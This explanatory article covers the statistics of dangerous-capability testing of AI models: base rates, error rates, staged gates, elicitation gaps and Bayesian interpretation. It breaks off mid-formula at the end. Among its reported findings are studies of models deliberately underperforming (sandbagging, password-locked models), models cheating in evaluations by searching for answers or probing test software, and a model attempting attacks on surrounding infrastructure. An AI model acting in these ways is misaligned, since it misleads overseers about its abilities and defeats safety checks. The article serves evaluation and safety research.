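# When to run dangerous-capability tests on AI models: rare hazards, noisy tests and staged testing

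## What is tested, at which points, and how a test can be wrong

A dangerous-capability test is a structured attempt to find out whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems on its own. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests on new systems, as do some government institutes and independent evaluators. The results help a company decide whether to keep training a model, let its staff use it or sell access to the public, and which safeguards to put in place first.

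The tests take time and can give both false positives and false negatives. Few of the models tested have newly crossed a danger threshold. Doctors who screen healthy people for a rare disease face much the same problem, and the arithmetic of medical screening applies to AI with some adjustments.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early and influential proposal in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. They defined extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its environment and keep itself running elsewhere. Their rule of thumb was to treat a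 model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it applies them harmfully unprompted. They wanted developers to test weaker models before a large training run, then test the new model at intervals during the run, before release and after updates. They wrote that even use inside the company could require testing first.

The tests that take the least effort to run are sets of questions or tasks that a computer scores, such as LAB-Bench for practical biology research and Cybench for computer security. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends comparing a model's scores on such benchmarks with those of models already open to the public, since the extra risk depends on what the new model adds. Tests with human participants take more effort. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe stand-in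 for the steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the difference in their success rates measures the model's contribution. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, estimates that mostly automated comparisons take days, and that tests of particular skills an attacker must have to succeed take from a few days to a couple of weeks. It says full simulations take so many resources that developers may be unable to run them on every model.

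OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, builds this difference in cost into its procedure. Every model within its scope goes through automated "scalable evaluations", each with a warning score set in advance. A committee can then ask for "deep dives", such as expert probing or laboratory studies. In medical terms, the scalable evaluations are a cheap, sensitive screening test, and the deep dives are a slower, more specific confirmatory test for the models that the screening flags.

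A gate is a point that a model may pass only after someone has considered a test result. If the result is positive, the developer can impose a hold, meaning a stop or a restriction. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one such hold. Early tests of Astra, then unreleased, could not rule out Critical ability, and the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements.

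### From pretraining to later updates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages, which overlap in practice. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, images or audio for weeks or months, and the model acquires broad knowledge. Only the people running the training normally have access to the model at this stage, though a thief who copied its files would too. The developer saves versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can test any of them.

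Post-training comes next. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The model gets better at particular tasks and at reasoning step by step, and more research staff and testers start working with it. Developers typically alternate between training and testing at this stage until the model meets their specifications. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A clean result on a pretraining checkpoint is therefore weaker evidence about the finished product than it once was.

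In internal deployment, the company uses the model for its own work, before or without releasing it. The model may hardly change, but employees across the company gain access, and the software around it can let it browse, run code and carry out long plans. Public release may not change the model's abilities, but it gives access to customers or to everyone. Developers that offer access only through their own servers can restrict it later, while those that publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Later updates add training, data or tools, so existing users may get a more capable system than the one that passed the tests. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant change in conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, can therefore call for a new assessment.

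These boundaries matter because different harms require different amounts of access. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide deployment, so developers can address it close to release. A model that takes unexpected actions by itself, or that a well-equipped adversary could steal, may pose a risk while still in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts its safeguards by research, internal deployment and external deployment. This division is coarser but often enough for planning tests.

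### Errors in both directions

Suppose a developer could test 1,000 model generations, 20 of which have crossed a danger threshold, with a test that correctly classifies 90% of those that have crossed it and 90% of those that haven't.

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test flags the model | 18 | 98 |
| Test clears the model | 2 | 882 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The 2 dangerous models the test clears are false negatives, and the 98 harmless models it flags are false positives. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models a test flags, here 18 out of 20, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of harmless models it clears, here 882 out of 980, or 0.90. The base rate is the probability, before any testing, that a model has crossed the threshold, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

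Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much without the other. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, shows this with R-Judge, a set of 571 records that a model must label safe or unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time yields a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0. This policy scores 0.690 on F1, a popular metric whose formula has no term for safe records correctly labeled safe, and outranks five of the 21 real models with usable answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

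Most capability tests produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the score that counts as positive. Lowering that threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more of the harmless ones, so a developer can raise a test's sensitivity without improving the test. Sensitivity falls when testers fail to draw out what a model can do, which is known as a failure of elicitation.

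### Rare models and rare behaviour

The 2% above is a share of models, not the rate at which a model gives dangerous answers. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to cause harm from its propensity to do so. A more capable model can have a lower propensity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cyberattack, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not. Yet in tests that tempted each model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task, Sol without its production safeguards attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

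Running more trials makes rare behaviour easier to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves on average once in 10,000 uses, with each use independent of the rest. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 trials is about 90%, since 0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.90. With 30,000 trials, that chance falls to about 5%. More trials help much less when a test measures a capability badly. For example, repeating a biology quiz that leaves out the laboratory skills that matter still doesn't test those skills.

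Capability tests try to measure what a model can do, even if it would normally refuse. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available supporting software, so that a low score does not merely reflect refusals.

### Where the line falls

Danger comes in degrees, so people have to choose where to set a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. One of the company's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether AI can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI needed a number, and a fifth is defensible, but if that pace is dangerous, making the same progress in a quarter of the time would hardly be safe.

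Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, give this a mathematical form. They place all danger on one scale, with the model's true level at y and the threshold at y\*. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u, the probability that they miss a crossing is

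P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y.

When the rate is a constant k, this reduces to exp(−k(y − y\*)). A model exactly at the threshold escapes every time, and the chance of a miss shrinks as the model climbs past it. Suppose that the tests catch 90% of models at some distance above the line. At half that distance they catch about 68%, and at twice the distance 99%. So a single figure for sensitivity is an average over models at various heights above the threshold, and it will flatter a test whose main job is to catch models that have only just crossed. (Bova and colleagues call r "test sensitivity", but it is a detection rate and not the share defined earlier.)

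Their model allows for false negatives but not false positives, because it assumes that an AI system always fails any test set above its true capability level.

Even the company that sets a threshold can find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026), explaining a revision of its safety policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. "Dangerous" here is shorthand for "above a stated threshold". A yes-or-no count treats flagging a model just above the threshold as a hit and flagging one just below it as a false alarm, although the two models differ little.

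### A worked example

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical developer. Its figures are illustrative and are not estimates of any real company's tests or losses.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---:|
| Base rate, per model generation | 2% |
| Screening test: sensitivity | 0.90 |
| Screening test: specificity | 0.90 |
| Confirmatory test: sensitivity | 0.85 |
| Confirmatory test: specificity | 0.98 |
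| Cost of a needless hold | 1 unit |
| Cost of an undetected dangerous model between pretraining and internal use | 1 unit |
| Cost of an undetected dangerous model during internal use | 10 units |
| Cost of an undetected dangerous model after release | 100 units |

A generation here means one new main model with all its checkpoints, so the chance that any one checkpoint has newly crossed the threshold is smaller. If the 2% were spread evenly over ten checkpoints, each would have about a 0.2% chance. The base rate may be far higher for a company close to a threshold. For example, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and placed Astra at Critical by 1 September.

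The confirmatory test is slightly less sensitive than the screening test but raises far fewer false alarms. Used alone on the thousand generations above, it would miss 3 of the 20 dangerous models and flag about 20 of the 980 harmless ones, compared with 98 for the screening test.

One unit of loss is the delay, idle staff and postponed benefits from one needless hold. These can be substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing the company's training environments, although a security incident prompted much of that work. The losses from a missed dangerous model rise with access and add up, so a model that nobody ever catches causes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 units. For simplicity, these figures assume that a hold prevents all later harm and that justified holds and the tests themselves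 cause no loss. The ratios are a matter of judgement. Setting 100 against 1 treats releasing one undetected dangerous model as equal to a hundred needless holds, and anyone who has a pandemic in mind may find that far too low.

Any testing schedule can be compared with two crude policies. A developer that never tests and never holds a model loses 0.02 × 111 = 2.22 units per generation on average. One that holds every model at the end of pretraining, without testing, loses 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 units. On these figures, holding every model loses less than holding none unless the base rate is below about 0.9%.

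## How to find out how often a test is wrong

The worked example assumes that the screening test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90. A real developer has to estimate both figures, usually without a set of models that everyone agrees are dangerous. Some of a test's errors come from chance, and standard formulas give their likely size. Others come from how people design and run the test, and developers need experiments to find them.

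### Sampling noise

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions that testers might have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to allow for this. If a model answers n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, and gets a share s of them right, the standard error of its score is

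SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The range s ± 1.96 × SE is a 95% confidence interval, which means ranges calculated this way contain the true score about 95% of the time.

Suppose the developer counts a score of 50% or more on a 200-question biology test as positive, and its model scores 46%. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 39% to 53%. The model tested negative, but its true score could easily be above 50%.

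The real uncertainty is often larger, because questions come in related groups. A model that misunderstands one laboratory procedure may get all five questions about it wrong, and those five answers are then worth little more than one. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s)(sⱼ − s))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in a group, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error by 10% on one reading test and tripled it on another. Suppose the 200 questions in the biology example form 40 groups of five, and the model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. The test then has only 40 independent results, and the interval widens to 31% to 61%.

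This noise causes misses. A model with a true score of 55% should test positive, but it will score below 50% about 7% of the time with 200 independent questions, and about 21% of the time with 40 all-or-nothing groups.

Asking each question several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in which questions the testers chose. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty ranges evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Detecting a three-point gap between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 970 independent questions under fairly favourable assumptions.

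Many people publish scores without accounting for all this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the correct confidence interval is twice as wide as the reported one. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for such tests, includes a new analysis of a public model ranking, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

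A test can also become too easy to give a useful number. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a model's "80% time horizon" in cybersecurity. This is the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks. The upper error bars on their horizons are therefore very long, and only harder tasks would shorten them.

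### Behaviour too rare to see

When testers look for a rare behaviour and never see it, the score is zero and the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which is useless. The "rule of three" gives a better answer. If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean run, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

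(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, a developer can rule out rates above about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 incidents a day in a product used a million times a day. If the 1,000 trials were 100 prompts tried ten times each, and the model's behavior depends only on the prompt, then n is really 100 and the bound is 3%.

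In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a test run that never produced the behaviour by measuring how close each prompt came to producing it. They estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest p to expect among, say, 100,000 prompts.

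Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among up to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, they came that close 86% of the time. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work.

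A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, though much better than a bare zero. The forecasts also assume that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts. Attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and the experiments did not cover that.

### Errors that more questions do not remove

When a model refuses to answer a test's questions, its score underestimates what it can do, and adding more questions doesn't fix this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The released version scored 0.0 on a test of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and strengthened its biology, it beat the human experts' score on the same test. The two versions' scores were much closer on most of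 the other biology tests, where the questions seemed harmless enough that the released version answered them. Even after the extra training, the model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot in a transcript than a refusal, because a model that ran out of time looks much like one that couldn't do the task. Recent models can work on a problem for millions of tokens (the fragments of text they read and write), and many tests stop them early. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which covers models released up to April 2026, found that models solved about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

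The size of this "elicitation gap" depends on the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with far larger compute budgets than usual. Scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They barely changed on HealthBench, a medical test, or on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that is already run with large budgets. Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. This scoring gives a model credit if any submission is correct, so it suits biological threats less well than threats such as computer break-ins, where the attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

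Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones. If a developer keeps the same test and budget for each new generation, the test may therefore become less sensitive. There may also be no natural point at which to stop raising the budget. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance kept rising with the logarithm of the budget, without a plateau.

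Test scores depend on the tester's skill as well as on money. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.6 model scored 0.21 when the company ran it on part of a test of AI research tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 when the company tested it, so the choice of tester made about ten times as much difference as the new model did.

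Tests can also raise false alarms because their tasks are usually easier than the real threat, leaving out the defenders, the laboratory work or the need to string many steps together. Wallace and colleagues say that success in their simulated computer networks would not guarantee that a model had reached OpenAI's High level, while failure would strongly suggest that it lacked necessary skills. Such a test is therefore better for screening models than for confirming that they have a dangerous capability.

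A model may also have been trained on the answers, because published questions and solutions find their way into the training data of later models. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance therefore includes removing test material from that data. Models that can browse may look for the answers during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some cybersecurity tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the testing software. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal the cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand so that cheating does not inflate its published scores, and it reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that gets the answer by breaking into the testing system has not shown the skill being tested, but the developer should still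 worry about its ability to break in.

### Hiding an ability to see whether testers find it

Measuring sensitivity directly requires models known to have the dangerous ability, and building those just to check a test would be reckless. Researchers instead hide an ordinary ability, such as writing code, in a model. Because they know the ability is there, they can count how often testers get the model to show it.

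Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used. This makes very capable models harder to test, because their hidden skills may exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports results equal to fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models by altering their internal activity as they run, without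 retraining.

An experiment can measure false alarms only if some of its models hide nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on some tests. Two of the other three had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without retraining them, then 80 more in which it could retrain them.

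| | Underperforming models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without retraining | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With retraining | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The team did worse than that table suggests, because in the second round it caught the model it had missed before but missed the one it had caught. It was also 95% sure that one harmless model was holding back. It was a copy of a small public model, padded to look bigger, so the testers had expected more of it. Tools that look inside the model don't settle the matter either. Deception detectors that read a model's internal activity pointed to one of the two underperformers, but the odd habits also set them off, and the team did not trust them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes such detectors as varying from model to model and generalising poorly across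 types of deception.

Retraining on one correct demonstration brought out the full ability of both underperforming models, although the team ran out of time to try it on the second during the game and confirmed that result only afterwards. It also sometimes raised the scores of harmless models by 10 points, and one underperforming model gained about 35 points on a test where it had been underperforming by only 13. A higher score after retraining is therefore poor evidence that a model was underperforming. A developer deciding whether to release a model can often accept this, since it mainly needs to know what the model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now.

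There are several reasons not to copy these detection rates into a testing plan. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than abilities a model withholds for its own reasons, and models that recognise tests may behave differently again. The underperforming models in the game all came from one base model, and the tests had clear right answers, which much of the work in a real attack does not. But the first team was trying hard to fool the second, so accidental underperformance could be easier to catch.

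The samples are also tiny. Catching one model out of two is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 1% to 99%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, testers would have to catch 29 planted abilities out of 29 to establish with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 0.90, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. They would have to clear 149 harmless models without a false alarm to establish a specificity of at least 0.98, the value for the confirmatory test in the worked example.

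Most of the harmless models a developer could find among its own and its competitors' older systems are far below the threshold. A test clears them easily, so its specificity looks better on them than it will be for a new model just under the threshold. Recent models that a slower, more thorough study has cleared are more informative.

Experiments with planted abilities measure only part of a test's sensitivity. Even a perfect record shows only that testers can get a model to do its best on the task, and the task may still be a poor guide to the threat. Suppose that testers elicit the full ability of 95% of dangerous models, and that 90% of those models score above the cut-off. If the 5% that are not fully elicited all score below it, the test's sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. Experiments with planted abilities can provide the first figure. The best evidence for the second is a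 comparison with realistic trials or, where there are none, expert judgement.

### Choosing the cut-off

The auditing game shows on a small scale how moving the cut-off trades misses for false alarms. The testers' final estimates of the chance of deliberate underperformance were 96% and 49% for the two models that were doing it, and 95%, 92% and 49% for the three that weren't. A cut-off of 90% catches one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flags two others. A cut-off of 96% catches the same model with no false alarms. A cut-off of 49% catches both but also flags the other three. Nobody could have known beforehand that 96% would do best, and with only five models it may well be luck.

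The hypothetical developer's screening test shows a smoother trade-off. Suppose harmless models score 50 on average and dangerous ones 75.6, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A cut-off of 62.8 then gives the sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 assumed earlier. The table shows the results of other cut-offs for 1,000 model generations, 20 of them dangerous. The last column gives the average loss if this is the only test and is run at the end of pretraining, with a loss of 111 units for each miss and 1 for each needless hold.

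| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Loss per generation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 55 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 302 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 155 | 0.29 |
| 62.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 98 | 0.32 |
| 70 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 5.7 | 22 | 0.66 |

The best cut-off is just under 60. In general, a developer should hold a model when the expected loss from letting it through exceeds the expected loss from a needless hold. If L is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier the score is from a dangerous model than from a harmless one, the condition is

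0.02 × L × 111 > 0.98 × 1, or L > 0.44

Because a miss causes a much larger loss than a false alarm, it makes sense to hold back some models whose scores are more typical of harmless models than of dangerous ones. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model were 10 units instead of 100, the required L would rise to about 2.3 and the best cut-off to about 66.

Because the score itself is uncertain, the cut-off should be lower. In the biology example, the developer could hold any model whose 95% interval reaches the 50% line. This means holding models that score about 43% or higher on a test with 200 independent questions, or about 47% or higher with 1,000, so a longer test would avoid some unnecessary holds.

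Weak elicitation may require a much larger safety buffer, which is the margin between the result that triggers action and the level regarded as dangerous. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a buffer to allow for poor elicitation, give some months' warning, and cover later improvements in technique. The post also accepts cheap or easy tests for models far from the threshold, as long as the test is sure to turn positive before the model becomes dangerous. The less predictable the link between the cheap test and the full one, the lower the cheap test's cut-off has to be. On AISI's figures, a developer that regarded a 14-hour time horizon as dangerous but tested with 2.5 million tokens would have to act on a measured horizon of about 2 hours.

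## What a positive result means when the hazard is rare

The hypothetical developer's screening test flags 116 of a thousand model generations, and 18 of those are dangerous. The test's positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, is therefore 18/116, or 15.5%. People often confuse this value with the test's sensitivity, which is 0.90. Of the 884 models the test clears, 2 (0.23%) are dangerous.

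Bayes' rule gives the same answers for any base rate, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The probability that a model is dangerous and tests positive is the base rate times the sensitivity. The probability that it is harmless and tests positive is (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a model with a positive result is dangerous:

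odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is sensitivity/(1 − specificity), here 0.90/0.10 = 9. The odds become 9 to 49, which is a probability of 9/(9 + 49), or 15.5%. For a negative result, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, or 1/9, so the odds fall to 1 to 441.

| Base rate | Probability of danger after a positive | Probability of danger after a negative | Flags per dangerous model found |
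|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 112 |
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.23% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 1.1 |

Every row uses the same test, so a developer can't interpret a positive result without knowing which row applies to its model.

### Setting the base rate for one model

The record of past crossings is a natural starting point, but it is short. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk in July 2025, according to the news site MENA TECH. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models crossed the High threshold in February 2026 and the Critical threshold in September 2026, making three crossings in about 14 months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that GPT-5 also counted as High in biology and chemistry. GPT-5 came after ChatGPT Agent, so this was not a new crossing.

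The number of models to divide by is harder to determine. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, held reports on 78 model releases by December 2026. Three crossings in 78 would be about 4%, but that divides OpenAI's crossings by every developer's releases, including models that were never likely to come near a threshold. Dividing by only OpenAI's most capable models would give a much higher figure.

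A developer with no crossings of its own has even less evidence for estimating the base rate. If n generations of its models have not crossed, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next one will. That chance is about 8% after ten generations and falls to 2% only after 48, so a base rate of 2% has to rest on evidence beyond the developer's own record.

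Counting positive tests instead of crossings gives too high a figure when crossings are rare. The screening test in the example flags 11.6% of models, although only 2% are dangerous. Epidemiologists correct for this by subtracting the expected share of false alarms and dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1:

(0.116 − 0.10)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02

With only a handful of models the correction is very unstable, and it needs good estimates of both error rates.

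The distance to the threshold is usually more informative. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete unaided doubles roughly every eight months. Suppose a developer regards 16-hour tasks as dangerous and trains a new generation every eight months. It expects the gain per generation to be normally distributed, with a mean of one doubling and a standard deviation of one doubling. If the previous model managed 2-hour tasks, the new one should manage about 4 hours, two doublings short of the threshold, and has about a 2% chance of reaching 16 hours. If the previous model managed 4 hours, the chance is 16%, and if it managed 8 hours, 50%. The base rate therefore rises as models approach a threshold, even when progress is steady.

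The estimate is sensitive to both inputs. If capabilities doubled every four months, the successor to the 2-hour model would have a 16% chance of crossing the threshold instead of 2%. Poor elicitation of the previous model could change the estimate more. If that model's time horizon was actually 14 hours but a small token budget had kept the test from showing it, as in AISI's comparison of budgets, the base rate would be about 79%.

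Results for earlier models are also a reasonable ground for assuming a low base rate when the new model is weaker than one that has already passed. Anthropic reasons this way in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could not automate top-level research rested on its assessment of a more capable predecessor. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so Anthropic tested that threshold again. Relying on an earlier result carries over any mistake in the earlier test.

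A narrow pass should raise the base rate for the next model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to develop novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. A 2% base rate would be hard to justify for a more capable successor. However, successive models can stay close to a threshold without crossing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is set below the Critical Capability Level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

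The developer should write down its base rate before seeing the new model's results. If it raises the base rate because of a high screening score and then applies Bayes' rule to the same score, it counts the evidence twice.

### Whether crossings are still rare

One objection to this approach is that dangerous models are no longer rare at the frontier, as the crossings of 2025 and 2026 suggest. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Late that year, MENA TECH quoted OpenAI as preparing "as if every new model could reach 'high' levels" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had good reason, since it reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking challenge in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored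 76% three months later.

In some of these cases, the company added safeguards because it couldn't rule out a capability, without establishing that the model had it. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as passing its lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons, but says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes. Counting such decisions therefore overstates how many models have actually crossed a threshold, by an unknown amount.

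Still, the objection holds for a company's most capable new model when the previous one came close to a threshold. The 20% and 50% rows then fit better than the 2% row, and the main risk is trusting a negative result too much. At a base rate of 50%, one in ten of the models that the screening test clears is dangerous.

Crossings remain rare for small updates, for weaker models in a product range and for thresholds that are still far off. They are also rare for individual checkpoints, since a model that crosses a threshold during training does so only once. A company needs a separate base rate for each pairing of model and threshold, because the same model might have a base rate of 2% for one hazard and 50% for another.

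### Spies, hackers and defendants

Other fields have dealt with low base rates for longer. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a lie detector more accurate than the research supported. If examiners set the test to catch 80% of spies, 1,606 people fail it and 8 of them are spies, a predictive value of 0.5%. If they set it to fail far fewer innocent people, 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Passing at that second setting gives almost no reassurance, because it lowers the probability that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%.

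The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff, and that agencies using it anyway should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors can use imperfect screening tests because they have a better test for people who screen positive, but the Council found no such test for people who fail a polygraph.

AI developers are better placed than polygraph examiners because they have slower, more specific tests. In the worked example, their base rate is also 20 times higher. Completing a task without cheating at least shows that a model can do it, whereas the polygraph records signs of stress that honest people show too. The comparison holds better for missed cases, since some models can underperform on purpose, much as the Council worried that trained spies could beat the polygraph.

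Computer security has far lower base rates. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day leave traces in ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 contain traces of a break-in. If a detector catches all of these and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. At very low base rates, this share depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces the share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%.

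A developer should still pay attention to sensitivity. Axelsson's base rate is a thousand times lower than the 2% in the example, and his guard has to sort through alarms every day. A developer has only a few new models a year and can put weeks of expert work into each alarm. One missed model could also do far more harm than one missed log record.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turned Bayes' rule around to ask how good a test must be. For a flag to be right with probability α at base rate π, the likelihood ratio must be at least

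α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

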